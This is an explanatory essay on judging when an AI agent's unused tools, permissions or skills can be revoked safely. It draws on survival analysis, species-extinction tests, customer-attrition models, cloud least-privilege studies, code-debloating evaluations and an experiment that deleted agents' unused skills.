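Suppose two similar agents have the same tool. Their logs contain four finished gaps between uses, of 10, 20, 30 and 80 days, and two unfinished gaps, which have lasted 50 and 200 days so far. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for such data in 1958. At each length where a gap ended, the operator calculates what share of the gaps that reached that length continued past it. The operator then multiplies the shares up to a given length to estimate the chance that a gap will last longer than that.

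| Gap length | Gaps that lasted this long | Share lasting longer (Kaplan-Meier) | Share lasting longer, ignoring unfinished gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6 | 5/6 = 83% | 75% |
| 20 days | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% | 50% |
| 30 days | 4 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% | 25% |
| 80 days | 2 | 50% × 1/2 = 25% | 0% |

The 50-day gap counts as running until day 50 and then drops out, which is why only two gaps remain at day 80.

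The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which takes the unfinished gaps into account, is that a quarter of gaps last longer than 80 days. An operator who ignored the unfinished gaps would conclude that none do, and that a 90-day limit is safe. Ignoring them makes limits too short because long gaps are the most likely to be still running when the log ends. It also makes the average gap too short. The four finished gaps average 35 days, but under steady demand the right estimate is the total length of all six gaps (390 days) divided by the four uses that ended one, or about 98 days.

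Logs can also begin partway through a gap. Suppose a third agent last used the tool on 1 January, logging began on 1 March, and the next use came on 10 April. The gap lasted 99 days, but it should not count in the first three rows of the table, because the log would have missed it if it had ended in January or February. It joins the count at day 59 instead, which statisticians call late entry. Three gaps are then running at day 80 instead of two, and the share lasting longer than 80 days becomes 33%. Counting the gap from the start would give 38%. If nobody knows when the agent last used the tool before logging began, the operator can leave the gap out.

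The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that whatever cut a gap short was unrelated to how much longer it would have lasted. A rolling rule that removes every tool after 90 days without use creates a different problem, because logs recorded under it contain no longer gaps and can't show how many would have ended on day 91 or day 300. To judge whether a 90-day limit is sensible, an operator needs records from before the rule began or from agents it didn't cover.

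### Why audits land in long gaps

An audit on a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps cover more dates. Suppose the gaps between a tool's uses alternate between 10 days and 90 days. The average gap is 50 days, but 90 of every 100 dates fall in a 90-day gap, so the gap an audit falls in averages 82 days.

A random date is more likely to fall in a long gap between uses than in a short one, which can make ordinary use look like the end of use. For example, a tool might have been idle for more than 30 days on 60% of dates, even though only half of its gaps last that long. If uses occur randomly at a constant average rate, the gap around a random date is on average twice as long as the average gap. With heavy-tailed gaps, the difference can be much larger.

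### Gaps that never end

In the table, the Kaplan-Meier estimate reaches 25% at day 80 and stays there until day 200. The remaining gaps may just be very long, or some of them may never end. A cure model allows for gaps that never end. The name comes from medicine, where some patients in a trial die of the disease and others are cured and never will. If π is the share of gaps that never end and S₀(t) is the survival function for the rest, then

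S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

After a tool has gone unused for a time s, the chance that its use has ended for good is π/S(s), where π is the share of gaps in use that never end and S(s) is the share of all gaps that last longer than s. Suppose 10% of gaps never end and the rest end at random at a constant rate. After 90 days without a use, the chance that use has ended is 68% for a tool normally used about once a month, but only 12% for one used about once a year.

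*Extinct or still out there?* (2017) applied a cure model to 99 mammals officially listed as extinct or possibly extinct. The model separates the traits that make extinction likely from those that affect how soon people find a surviving species. According to a 2016 description of the work by Oxford Mathematics, the Saudi gazelle had a 95% chance of being extinct after 79 years without a sighting, and the Chinese river dolphin had a 72% chance after nine. People had searched intensively for the dolphin but very little for the gazelle. Similarly, an agent's non-use of a tool is stronger evidence that it has stopped using the tool if it has had many tasks on which it could have used it.

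Oxford Mathematics also said these chances would reach 100% in 2039 for the gazelle and 2034 for the dolphin. But no length of time without a sighting makes extinction certain. The 100% presumably comes from the model's assumption that a surviving species will be seen within some maximum time. An operator who treats the longest gap on record as the longest possible gap makes the same mistake.

An operator with a short record also can't distinguish tools that the agent will never use from tools that it uses very rarely. Suppose 25 tools have all gone unused for a year. If the agent uses each of them about once in 20 years, there is still a 29% chance that all 25 would go unused for that long. Over the next year, the chance of a use is zero for a tool the agent will never use and about 5% for one it uses every 20 years. That difference matters only if not having the tool when it's needed would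 do serious damage.

### The extinction test

Biologists used to declare a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. Smith and Solow (2011), in *Missing and presumed lost*, call rules like this ad hoc. They cite the coelacanth, a fish that nobody had recorded alive until 1938.

Andrew Solow, one of the two, had proposed an alternative in 1993 that takes account of how often people saw the species before the silence began. Suppose a record covers T days and contains n uses of a tool, the last of them on day t. If demand was steady throughout, each use was equally likely to fall on any of the T days, so each had a chance of t/T of falling in the first t days. The chance that all n of them did is

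(t/T)^n

If a pause this long would be very unlikely under steady demand, the operator has reason to think that use of the capability has ended.

Suppose an agent last used each of two tools on day 200, and the audit is on day 290. For a tool it had used 6 times, the chance of a last use that early is 11%. For a tool it had used 20 times, the chance is 0.06%. Both tools have gone unused for 90 days, so a 90-day rule would remove both, even though the evidence that use has ended is far stronger for the second.

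The formula also gives each tool its own window. With a last use on day 200, the chance falls to 5% after 32 silent days if there were 20 uses, after 130 days if there were 6, and after 694 days if there were only 2. With a single use, it would take more than ten years. To apply the test, an operator needs the number of uses as well as the date of the last one, but AWS's last-accessed dates don't include a count.

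The 11% is easy to misread as the chance that the agent still needs the tool. It is the chance of such an early last use if demand had continued. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, review this test and its successors, and they include a Bayesian version. The silence multiplies the odds that use continues by

(n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n−1) − 1)

This comes to 0.92 for the tool with 6 uses and 0.016 for the tool with 20. An operator who started with even odds would therefore put the chance that use continues at 48% for the first tool and 1.6% for the second. The calculation assumes that, if use ended, it was equally likely to have done so at any point in the record.

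If the record starts with the tool's first use, McCrea and colleagues advise leaving that use out of n, because it set the starting date and can't also count as evidence. For the tool with 6 uses, this raises the chance from 11% to 16%. Several sightings at the same place on the same day may count as one, and a burst of calls during a single task should likewise count as one use.

The assumption of steady demand is harder to check. Smith and Solow apply the test to the Caribbean monk seal, which people saw in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. The 1915 sighting marks the start of the record, which leaves four. If the seal still existed in 2011 and sightings had stayed equally likely throughout, the chance that all four would fall by 1952 was (37/96)^4, or 2.2%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the seal counts as extinct. But if sightings were already becoming rarer before 1952, the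 chance is 17%, which is too high to conclude that. Smith and Solow see no sign of such a decline in the record, but five sightings are hardly enough to show one.

An agent's use of a tool may well decline gradually, for example when a team moves its work to a newer system over several months. The old tool might still be needed for a few remaining cases, and a test that assumes steady demand would lead to its removal too soon.

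### Customers who leave without notice

Customers of a clothes shop have no contract to cancel, so the shop can't tell directly whether someone who has stopped coming has left for good. *Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987) shows how to use the number and timing of a customer's purchases to calculate the probability that the customer is still active. Its model, now known as Pareto/NBD, assumes that each active customer buys at random at a constant rate λ and may leave for good at any moment, at a constant rate μ. Both rates differ between customers.

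Fader and Hardie (2005), in *A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions*, wrote a guide to the mathematics because many readers found the original daunting. It is much simpler if we already know both rates. Suppose an agent has not used a tool for a time s. If use hasn't ended, then neither a use nor an ending occurred during s, which has probability e^(−(λ+μ)s). The alternative is that use ended at some moment during the silence, with no use between the start of the silence and that moment. Adding up the probabilities for all such moments gives (μ/(λ+μ))(1 − e^(−(λ+μ)s)). Dividing the probability for continued use by the total for both cases gives

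chance that use has not ended = 1 / (1 + (μ/(λ+μ))(e^((λ+μ)s) − 1))

The table uses μ = 0.5 a year, which means that an agent goes on needing a tool for two years on average.

| Use rate before any ending | Chance that use has not ended after 90 silent days | Chance of a use in the next year | Silence before the chance that use has not ended falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 87% | 45% | 2.7 years |
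| Once a quarter | 82% | 72% | 14 months |
| Once a month | 55% | 52% | 6 months |
| Once a week | 0.03% | 0.02% | 53 days |

A 90-day rule removes all four tools. It leaves the weekly tool exposed five weeks longer than necessary, but it removes the quarterly tool much too soon, since the agent will probably use that tool again within the year. No single window suits both, because a gap of the same length is much stronger evidence that the agent has stopped using a weekly tool than a quarterly one.

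Of the three tools, the quarterly one is the most likely to be used in the next year. Ninety days without a call is only weak evidence that it has fallen out of use, but it is a good reason to doubt that the monthly tool is still in use. The yearly tool is slightly more likely than the quarterly one to still be in use, but it could easily go another year without a call.

These results depend on μ. If agents needed each tool for an average of ten years instead of two, the monthly tool would have an 87% chance of still being in use after 90 silent days, instead of 55%. An operator can estimate μ and the spread of λ from the records of many tools together, as the full model does with customers. CLVTools, a software package for these models, bases each customer's forecast on that customer's purchases and the pattern across all customers.

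Two of the statistical model's assumptions fit agents rather badly. The first is that an agent stops using each tool independently of the others, but a new AI model or a change of duties can end its use of a dozen tools on the same day. The second is that uses come at random. If a job has run on the first of every month for two years and then misses three runs, something has probably changed, and the 55% in the table is too high.

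### How the models did on later data

Checking these methods is difficult because nobody records the day a customer leaves or a tool stops being useful. A textbook chapter, *Customer-Base Analysis and Latent Attrition Models*, explains that the models estimate the probability that a customer has left because the data has no label for it. Researchers therefore fit a model to the early part of a record and test it on purchases in the later part.

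In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared the Pareto/NBD model with the rules of thumb that managers use, such as treating a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. At a clothing retailer, the rule of thumb correctly classified 83% of customers as active or inactive, compared with 75% for the model. At an airline the scores were 77% and 74%, and at an online CD shop both methods scored 77%. The model did better only at forecasting total purchases across all customers.

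This result weakens the case against fixed windows, because a fixed window did at least as well as the more complicated method. The scoring may partly explain the result, since customers can be active without buying anything during the test period. Similarly, the yearly tool in the table has an 87% chance of still being in use but only a 45% chance of being used in the next year. The managers had also chosen their limits for one kind of business, where customers' buying rates probably vary less than an agent's rates of tool use, since an agent may run shell commands every minute and file a tax return once a year.

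*A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* later tested the models against rules of thumb on four kinds of forecast, including which customers would buy at least once in a given period, and found that the models did better. An operator still shouldn't assume that a model will beat a well-chosen limit, and should test both on old logs first.

Forecasts of later purchases seem more trustworthy than estimates of which customers have left. When Kinshuk Jerath, Peter Fader and Bruce Hardie compared several models on two data sets in 2011, the models' estimates of departures sometimes differed dramatically. An operator can mostly avoid this problem by estimating the chance that the agent will use the capability within the horizon, then checking that estimate against later logs.

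Biologists can check their conclusions differently, because a single reliable sighting disproves an extinction. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* (Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues, 2020) describes the Aldabra banded snail, which nobody had seen since 1997. Targeted searches failed to find it in 2005 and 2006, and a researcher declared it extinct in 2007, but it turned up again in 2014.

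Such cases are fairly common. *Rediscovery of disappeared species* (2011) reports at least 351 rediscovered amphibians, birds and mammals over 122 years, though not all of these had been declared extinct. *The World's Rediscovered Species* reports that researchers had considered only 106 species extinct before their rediscovery, and that most rediscovered species had been so rare or hard to find that their original description was the only confirmed record. For those species, a long gap without sightings was not strong evidence of extinction.

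The count of rediscovered species also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Methods Blog's *Inferring Extinction* (2016) points out that some species must have still been alive when they were declared extinct, a mistake biologists call the "Romeo error", and then died out unseen. The count therefore can't give an error rate for the statistical tests, and many of the declarations didn't rely on those tests anyway.

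The cause of a disappearance affects how reliably it indicates a permanent end. Fisher and Blomberg (2010), in *Correlates of rediscovery and the detectability of extinction in mammals*, found that people were much more likely to wrongly classify a mammal as extinct if it had lost habitat than if it had suffered from hunting, disease or introduced predators. Similarly, an operator who knows why an agent stopped using a tool, for instance because its owner moved the work elsewhere, has better evidence about whether the use has ended than non-use alone provides.

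Laboratory populations allow a cleaner test because researchers can see when the last individual dies. Worsfold, Clements and colleagues (2013), in *Experimentally testing the accuracy of an extinction estimator*, used microbe populations and simulated searches to produce sighting records, then estimated the extinction dates from the most recent sightings. The estimates were generally accurate, though some were too early and others too late.

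*Extinction and environmental change* (Clements, 2014) extended this to six methods, including Solow's 1993 test, and added records of eight wild populations that had died out. No method was best in every situation. On a sample record of 16 sightings between 1907 and 1931, the six methods gave extinction dates from 1935 to 1950. *The use of sighting records to infer species extinctions* (Rivadeneira, Hunt and Roy, 2009) simulated seven methods and found that many did poorly when the chance of a sighting declined over time, the same weakness seen with the monk seal.

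Doubtful sightings can matter even more than the choice of formula. Kodikara and colleagues estimate that the ivory-billed woodpecker died out in about 1940, soon after the last sighting with physical evidence. They note that *A fast re-sampling method for using reliability ratings of sightings* (2019), which weights each sighting by its reliability, put the date much closer to 2009. Usage logs also contain doubtful entries, such as Google Cloud's permission checks. A single doubtful entry can make a tool the agent abandoned a year ago look as though it was used yesterday.

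### Capabilities with no uses at all

None of these methods works directly for a capability that the agent has never used. Such a capability has no gaps between uses to measure and no last use to enter into the extinction test. The customer model starts each customer's record at the first purchase, so an operator applying it here would have to start the record on the day of the grant and assume that the agent needed the capability then, which may not have been true.

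The closest problem in biology is deciding whether a species with very few sightings is extinct. *Inferring extinction of mammals from sighting records, threats, and biological traits* (2012) reports that 70% of supposedly extinct mammals have fewer than five sightings, too few for the usual tests. The study instead used what happened to other missing mammals, applying Cox regression, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each trait. For species with enough sightings to compare the two approaches, scores from one version of the model correlated with those from a test that assumes a steady rate of sightings.

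An operator can do the same with other agents. The operator would study the first use after the grant, and the traits might include the agent's duties, its model and the kind of tool. The data could show, for example, that agents handling invoices are three times as likely as others to start using a ledger tool in any given week.

With a small group of similar agents, simple counting may be enough. Suppose 20 agents have had a tool for a year. Six first used it within 90 days, two first used it later in the year, and 12 never did. A new agent that hasn't used the tool after 90 days is like the 14 that hadn't used it by then. Two of those 14 went on to use it, so the estimated chance that the new agent will do so before its first year ends is 14%. This estimate is very rough because there are so few agents, and its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 43%.

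If some of the 20 agents had lost the tool during the year, the operator could count each as unfinished from the date of removal and use the Kaplan-Meier method.

The comparison fails if something other than lack of need keeps all the agents from using the tool, such as a search step that never returns it.

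## How often revocation rules err

The models so far estimate whether an agent will use one tool again. A revocation rule acts on hundreds of capabilities at once, and there are several ways to count its mistakes, some of which make the same rule look far better than others do.

### Two error rates

Suppose an operator audits an agent's 1,000 grants, each for one capability. The agent will need 40 of them in the next year, but during the observation window it used only 20 of those 40 and none of the other 960. The operator removes all 980 unused grants.

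| | Needed in the next year | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| Kept | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The removal error rate is the share of removals that are false revocations, here 20/980, or 2%. The loss rate is the share of needed capabilities that the operator removes, here 20/40, or 50%. Reporting only that 98% of the removals were correct could make the audit look successful even though the agent lost half of the capabilities it needs.

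A removal error rate may also be low mainly because the agent held many permissions it didn't need, rather than because the rule is accurate. If the agent had held another 9,000 permissions that it never needs, it would have lost the same 20 capabilities, but the rate would have been 0.2%. Most cloud identities hold far more permissions than they use, so the first clean-up of almost any system will have a low removal error rate.

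The removal error rate can be much higher in later clean-ups. Suppose the operator restores the 20 capabilities and repeats the audit a year later, with the agent's needs unchanged. Only 40 grants remain and the agent needs all of them, so every removal is now wrong. If half of them go unused again, the loss rate is still 50%, but the removal error rate has risen from 2% to 100%. A rule that did well in the first clean-up may therefore be a bad one to keep applying.

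Some studies count requests instead of capabilities and report a denial rate, the share of an agent's requests that the new policy would refuse. Suppose an agent needs 40 capabilities and the policy removes 20 of them. If the agent makes 1,000 requests with each capability it kept and tries to make one with each it lost, the policy refuses 20 of 20,020 requests, or 0.1%. So a policy can allow 99.9% of requests and still remove half the capabilities the agent needs.

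### How errors add up

Even a low loss rate makes a false revocation likely when an agent needs many capabilities. If it needs 200 and each has a 1% chance of removal, the chance of at least one false revocation is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, and the expected number is two. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a loss rate of about 1 in 3,900.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, but capabilities that serve the same job tend to go unused together. In the extreme case, where all 200 serve one job, the agent has a 1% chance of losing all of them and otherwise loses none. The expected number of false revocations is still two. Most agents probably fall between these two cases, with fewer incidents than the independent calculation suggests but more capabilities missing in each.

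Errors also accumulate. If each quarterly audit has an independent 1% chance of removing each capability the agent needs, and nobody restores any, an agent that needs 200 capabilities will lose about 15 of them in two years.

### How long a tool survives a rolling rule

A rolling rule removes a tool as soon as any gap between uses reaches the limit. Every tool eventually has a gap that long, even if the agent's need for it never changes. We can calculate the average time until this happens.

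Uses arrive at rate λ, and each has a chance e^(−λT) of being followed by a gap of at least T. If the operator only noted these gaps and removed nothing, a gap would reach the limit once every e^(λT)/λ on average. Part of that interval is the wait for the next use after a gap has reached the limit, which averages 1/λ. The rest is the time from a use until a gap next reaches the limit, which is how long the tool would survive:

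average time until removal = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ

If a tool is used at random, independent times at a constant average rate λ, and is removed after going unused for a time T, the average time until removal is (e^(λT) − 1)/λ. For a tool used 12 times a year on average and a 90-day limit, λT is 2.96 and e^(λT) is 19.3, so the average time until removal is 18.3/12, or about 1.5 years.

| Average demand | 30-day limit | 90-day limit | 180-day limit |
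|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 16 months | over 7,000 years | billions of years |
| Once every two weeks | 3.5 months | 24 years | almost 15,000 years |
| Once a month | 7 weeks | 18 months | 31 years |
| Once a quarter | 5 weeks | 5 months | 19 months |
| Once a year | 31 days | 102 days | 233 days |

The times differ so much because λT is in the exponent. A 90-day rolling rule will practically never remove a weekly tool by mistake, but a monthly tool lasts only 18 months on average. Doubling the limit to 180 days makes the monthly tool last about 20 times as long but makes little difference for a yearly one.

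Many removals also happen earlier than the average. A rolling 90-day rule has a 46% chance of removing a monthly tool within a year, compared with 5% for a single audit. An agent with 40 such tools would lose about 18 in the first year. If the operator restored each tool as soon as the agent needed it again, they would make about 25 restorations a year.

All of this assumes that the agent uses each tool at random times. A tool used on the first of every month never reaches the limit, while one used in bursts will usually reach it sooner than the table shows.

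### A test on human users

Researchers can measure a rule's errors by applying it to an old log and checking what people did next. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, did this with 4.7 million AWS log events from 38 people at a software company, covering 16 months. The log is unusually good for this purpose because the company allowed its users to do everything, so nobody had already lost a permission they would otherwise have used.

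The researchers built a policy from the events in an observation period, scored it on the period immediately after, then moved both periods along the log. They counted a false negative whenever the policy would have denied something a user tried to do. Since users started with every permission, a false negative corresponds to a false revocation.

Sanders and Yue count every attempt separately, so their score is a denial rate, not a loss rate. An attempt to use a privilege also doesn't prove that it was needed, although in their conference slides they describe false negatives as denied privileges "which were needed".

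One of the policies they tested is very close to an ordinary revocation rule. It gives users only the permissions they exercised in the observation period. The ten periods tested ranged from 3 to 120 days. Longer periods led to fewer wrongly denied requests but left more unused permissions in place.

The published results are a single curve that plots one error against the other. The area under it is 0.9269, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This doesn't mean the policy was right 93% of the time. The score combines all ten windows, so it doesn't give the denial rate for the 90-day window that cloud companies favour.

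Their own method did much better, with an area of 0.9973. It looks for combinations of attributes that are common in the log, such as a user, a cloud service, a type of operation and a location, and turns the best combination into a rule. It repeats this on the remaining events until a rule covers every event. Each choice is a trade-off between covering more of the log and granting less unused access, and the administrator sets the weight given to each. A rule may permit actions that a user has never taken but that resemble their past actions.

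With 30 days of data, this method could wrongly deny fewer requests than the simple policy did with 120, so generalising better from the log helped more than three extra months of data. More data didn't always help the method, as the area rose from 0.9963 with 7 days to 0.9993 with 30, then fell to 0.9987 with 60. The patent application *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (Sanders and Yue, 2020) suggests this is because old and less relevant permissions can make predictions less accurate.

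These scores look excellent partly because of what they count. Common requests dominate the denial rate, as in the example with 20,020 requests. The researchers instead calculate the rate for unused access over every valid combination of attributes. The comparison with the simple policy had at least 1.5 billion combinations, so an error rate of 1% would permit about 15 million that should be blocked.

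The paper's activity figures suggest a much higher loss rate. The average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the full 16 months. So a policy based on a typical month would leave out more than half of those 168 actions. The comparison is rough, because people joined and left, and some of the actions were probably one-off jobs. But a month of records still seems unlikely to cover most of what these people would need.

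An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018), used 5.2 million AWS log entries to compare the simple policy with an unsupervised and a supervised method of generating policies. The patent application describes an unsupervised method that groups users who behave alike and gives everyone in a group all the permissions that any member has used. It also describes a supervised method that trains a classifier on past requests, with features such as the service, the action and whether it was a weekend. According to the 2019 paper, the simple policy did quite well against the more sophisticated methods when both kinds of error counted equally.

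### A test on AWS roles

D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) at AWS got much cleaner results on a different kind of account. Their paper, *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describes a tool that takes a policy and a log and finds the strictest readable version that still allows every request in the log. A readable version keeps the structure of the original policy and only narrows its terms.

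In one example, a university course's teaching assistants may perform any read operation on any course file. The log shows them only downloading files from the autumn-term folder, so the tool narrows the policy to downloads from that folder. The assistants can still download files there that weren't in the log, but they lose every other read operation, on the assumption that they don't need operations they haven't used.

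The researchers tried the tool on 11 roles in four AWS accounts that colleagues had volunteered, using three months of logs from 2023. A role is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on. The tool removed an average of 76% of each role's permitted actions and cut the total across all 11 roles from 1,278 to 67.

To look for false revocations, the researchers built policies from only the first part of each log. Policies built from the first 5% of requests allowed everything in the log for six of the 11 roles. When the first 10% was used, one role's policy allowed only 62% of requests. When the first half was used, all 11 policies allowed every request.

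The early policies failed because the work changed over time. The logs began with requests to create resources or write data, and the requests to delete those resources or move that data came later. Agents' projects often follow the same order, so a rule based on an agent's first two weeks may keep the permissions needed for setup and remove those needed for cleanup.

Eleven perfect scores are encouraging, but the sample is small and wasn't randomly chosen. Even if 24% of roles like these would have had some request wrongly denied, there would still be a 5% chance that 11 randomly chosen roles all passed.

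The test also covers a short period. Half of a three-month log is about six weeks, so D'Antoni and colleagues showed that six weeks of requests predicted the next six. They conclude that their policies generalise well when the log spans more than two months, but the test provides very little evidence about yearly needs. A yearly job can reveal a wrongly removed permission only if it falls in the second half of the log. If it falls in the first half, the policy includes it and the test counts a success. If it falls in the other nine months, it isn't in the test at all. Even if all 11 roles had one yearly job each, on random dates, there would be a 23% chance that none fell in the second half and the policies got the same perfect score.

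A second experiment started from lists of unused actions, which is closer to what a revocation rule does. The researchers took six roles from two accounts and had the tool write a rule denying the actions that AWS's analyzer had marked as unused over 180 days. The tool's first version denied every possible action for all six roles. It looked for a single name pattern that covered all the unused actions, and when these came from different AWS services, the only pattern that covered them also matched every other action.

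After a correction, the tool cut the permitted actions by 57% on average, and the researchers confirmed that the roles kept every action not on the lists. They didn't check the new policies against later requests, so the experiment gives no error rate for a 180-day window.

### Whether agents resemble people or programs

Sanders and Yue left out accounts that belong to programs. They found these accounts "very consistent" and thought accurate policies for them were easy to derive directly from the logs. They give no error rates for these accounts, but data from the AWS roles suggest they were right. Those roles each made 65,000 to 322,000 requests in three months, and policies with only 2 to 20 actions covered all of the requests. The people in Sanders and Yue's study averaged about 124,000 requests each over 16 months but used 168 different actions.

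Whether an AI agent's needs are more like an ordinary program's or a person's depends on where its work comes from. An agent that matches invoices to payments every night should look much like an ordinary program. A coding assistant gets its tasks from people, so its needs will vary about as much as theirs do.

Agents can be less predictable than either group because an operator can replace an agent's model in an afternoon. A person's habits change gradually, and an ordinary program does the same thing until somebody rewrites it. Neither study included a change like replacing a model.

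An operator can find out how often its own rule would err by repeating the test. The operator takes a log from before any revocation rule was in force, applies the rule as if auditing on a past date, and counts how many of the capabilities it would have removed the agent went on to use within the horizon. The count should be of capabilities, not requests, for the reasons above. A quick first check is to compare how many different capabilities the agent uses in a typical month with how many it uses in a year. If the numbers are close, a short window may be enough for everything except yearly jobs.

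### Google's predictions

Google Cloud's recommender uses a machine-learning model to predict which unused permissions a user will need. Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, explain that 90 days of records can miss a permission that is still needed, because its user was on holiday or a scheduled job rarely runs. Collecting records for longer would fill some of these gaps, but Google wants to make timely recommendations.

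The recommender therefore adds the predicted permissions to those the user exercised in those 90 days and looks for the least permissive role, or combination of roles, that covers them all. In Google's example, a user has more than 2,000 permissions but mostly works with virtual machines and occasionally opens stored files. The recommender replaces her broad role with one for managing virtual machines and one for viewing files.

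Standard roles provide some extra protection against mistaken removals, because they usually include permissions that the user hasn't used and probably won't need. Google Cloud can also suggest a custom role with only the recommended permissions. This follows least privilege more strictly, but the user is more likely to lack a permission if the model failed to predict the need for it.

The model probably does worst on rare needs. To protect customers' privacy, Google trains it only on patterns of use that are common enough across its cloud. The rare patterns it discards are also the ones that 90 days of records are most likely to miss.

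Google hasn't published an accuracy figure for its role recommendations in its launch post, documentation or advice to customers. In Google Cloud's *Role recommendations best practices*, it warns that it "cannot guarantee" that its recommendations will never block access someone needs. It suggests that customers who automate the process still review some changes by hand, such as those that affect many permissions or a particular role.

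Some unused permissions are needed later, and the most useful figure would be the share of these that the model had kept. Google could estimate it by running the recommender on old records. The number of recommendations that customers reverse would be easier to collect, but it would leave out everyone who lost a permission and found another way to do the job.

### Programs that lost their unused code

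Software engineers have tested more severely whether non-use justifies removal. Debloating tools shrink a program by deleting code that its users don't need, partly to leave attackers less code to exploit. Some of these tools run the program on a set of test inputs and delete code that the tests don't require. Others analyse the code without running it to find parts that can never run under a chosen setting.

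Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, worked out by hand which code 11 programs needed for a chosen function. Two of the researchers did this separately for each program and agreed almost completely. They then compared the results with the output of seven tools. The loss rates were very high for the tools that relied on trial runs:

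| Tool | Method | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | Trial runs | 73% | 10% |
| Blade | Trial runs | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | Trial runs | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Trial runs and code analysis | 29% | 57% |
| Trimmer | Code analysis | 6% | 66% |
| LMCAS | Code analysis | 5% | 85% |
| OCCAM | Code analysis | 0% | 80% |

These are averages over the programs each tool could process. The top four rows count lines of code and the bottom three count functions, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, the trade-off between false revocation and false retention is clear.

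The removal error rates were high too, because useless code was much rarer than useless permissions are in a typical cloud account. Of the 5,673 lines in mkdir, a program that creates folders, 2,967 were necessary for the chosen function. Blade deleted 90% of the necessary lines and 96% of the others, so about half of its deletions were wrong.

The deleted code often handled errors. For example, mkdir reports an error if the operating system fails to create a folder. None of the tests caused that failure, so Cov deleted the code for reporting it. Bilal and colleagues argue that more tests of the usual kind wouldn't help, because they vary what the user types and leave the rest of the computer in working order.

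In another case, Blade was trimming rm, a program that deletes files. It removed a check that stops rm from entering the wrong folders, then tested the result. The trimmed program deleted the test system's folder of essential programs, and the process crashed.

Removing part of a capability can be worse than removing none of it. CovA trimmed the compression program gzip so that it would only decompress files, but left some of the compression code in place. When asked to compress a file, the trimmed program deleted the original without creating a compressed copy. Something similar could happen to an agent that archives files by copying them and then deleting the originals. If it rarely archives anything, an operator might remove its permission to write to the archive but leave its permission to delete, which it uses for other work. If the agent then tried to archive files without checking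 that the copy had succeeded, it would destroy them.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs. Of the trimmed programs the tools produced, 36.6% failed at functions they were supposed to keep. On programs of medium or high complexity, only 22% of attempts succeeded. Further tests with many varied inputs showed that only 13% of all attempts had produced a trimmed program that was both correct and robust.

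Not all of these failures came from mistaking unused code for useless code. Some of the ten tools don't use trial runs, and a tool can also break a program by rewriting it badly. Results also differed widely between two tools that did use trial runs. Of the 16 trimmed programs that Razor produced, 15 completed the researchers' performance tests, compared with 1 of the 19 from the trial-run version of Binary Reduce.

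Removing permissions from an agent should cause less damage than trimming code from a program, because the lines of a program depend closely on each other and a short set of tests exercises much less than 90 days of real work does. An agent that tries to use a permission it has lost also normally gets a clear refusal. Some trimmed programs kept running, and one that had lost its response to invalid input went into an endless loop.

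The way these errors stayed hidden is more relevant to agents. Developers of trial-run tools mostly reported little or no loss of correctness because they checked each trimmed program with the same kinds of tests that had guided the trimming. Replaying last quarter's tasks after removing an agent's unused tools would be just as falsely reassuring, since the agent did those tasks without the tools the first time.

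## What happened when agents' unused skills and tools were removed

A better test than replaying old tasks is to remove what an agent doesn't use, let it keep working, and compare its results with those of an agent that kept everything. Tam and colleagues did this with skills. Their agent works on one problem at a time, either a machine-learning competition or a piece of code to speed up on a graphics processor. It makes 100 attempts at each competition and 50 at each piece of code. After every attempt it gets a score and can write down lessons as skills for later attempts. In the baseline version, the skill library only grows. The other version follows their rule and deletes a skill once it has gone five attempts without being selected.

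The average gain of 4.1% came from improvements for all three models on both kinds of problem:

| Model | Improvement on competitions | Improvement on code speed | Skills selected per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7% | 6.8% | 6.4 to 7.1 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.7% | 5.5% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| gpt-6-sol | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Agents that kept every skill in their library did only 2.1% better than agents with no skills, so deleting skills added about twice as much as the library itself.

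The smaller library may not be the main reason, though. With gpt-oss-120b, deletion left 31 skills at the end of a competition, compared with 312 in the baseline. Another version, which turned successful skills into permanent instructions, ended with 330 skills but scored almost the same as deletion (73.6 against 73.8, on a scale where 100 earns a gold medal). Across all six tests, that version improved results by 3.0%.

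### Why the test says little about rare needs

Each library in this experiment starts empty and serves a single problem, so the agent never moves on to a different kind of work and finds that it deleted something it now needs. That could happen to a working agent under a 90-day rule.

The scoring also hides some mistaken deletions. Only the best of the 100 attempts in a competition counts, so an attempt that fails because a skill was deleted lowers the score only if it would otherwise have been the best. An agent that files a tax return, by contrast, usually gets one attempt. In the competitions, the agent can also easily repair a mistaken deletion by writing the same lesson down again.

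The meaning of non-use depends on the model, as the last column of the table shows. In five attempts, gpt-oss-120b makes about 34 selections on average and gpt-6-sol makes about three. So with gpt-6-sol, only about three skills can survive the rule, apart from very new ones, however many would be useful. If an operator switched from gpt-oss-120b to gpt-6-sol, the rule would delete most of the library even though the work hadn't changed. The operator would have to raise the limit from five attempts to about 60 to give the skills as many chances of selection as before.

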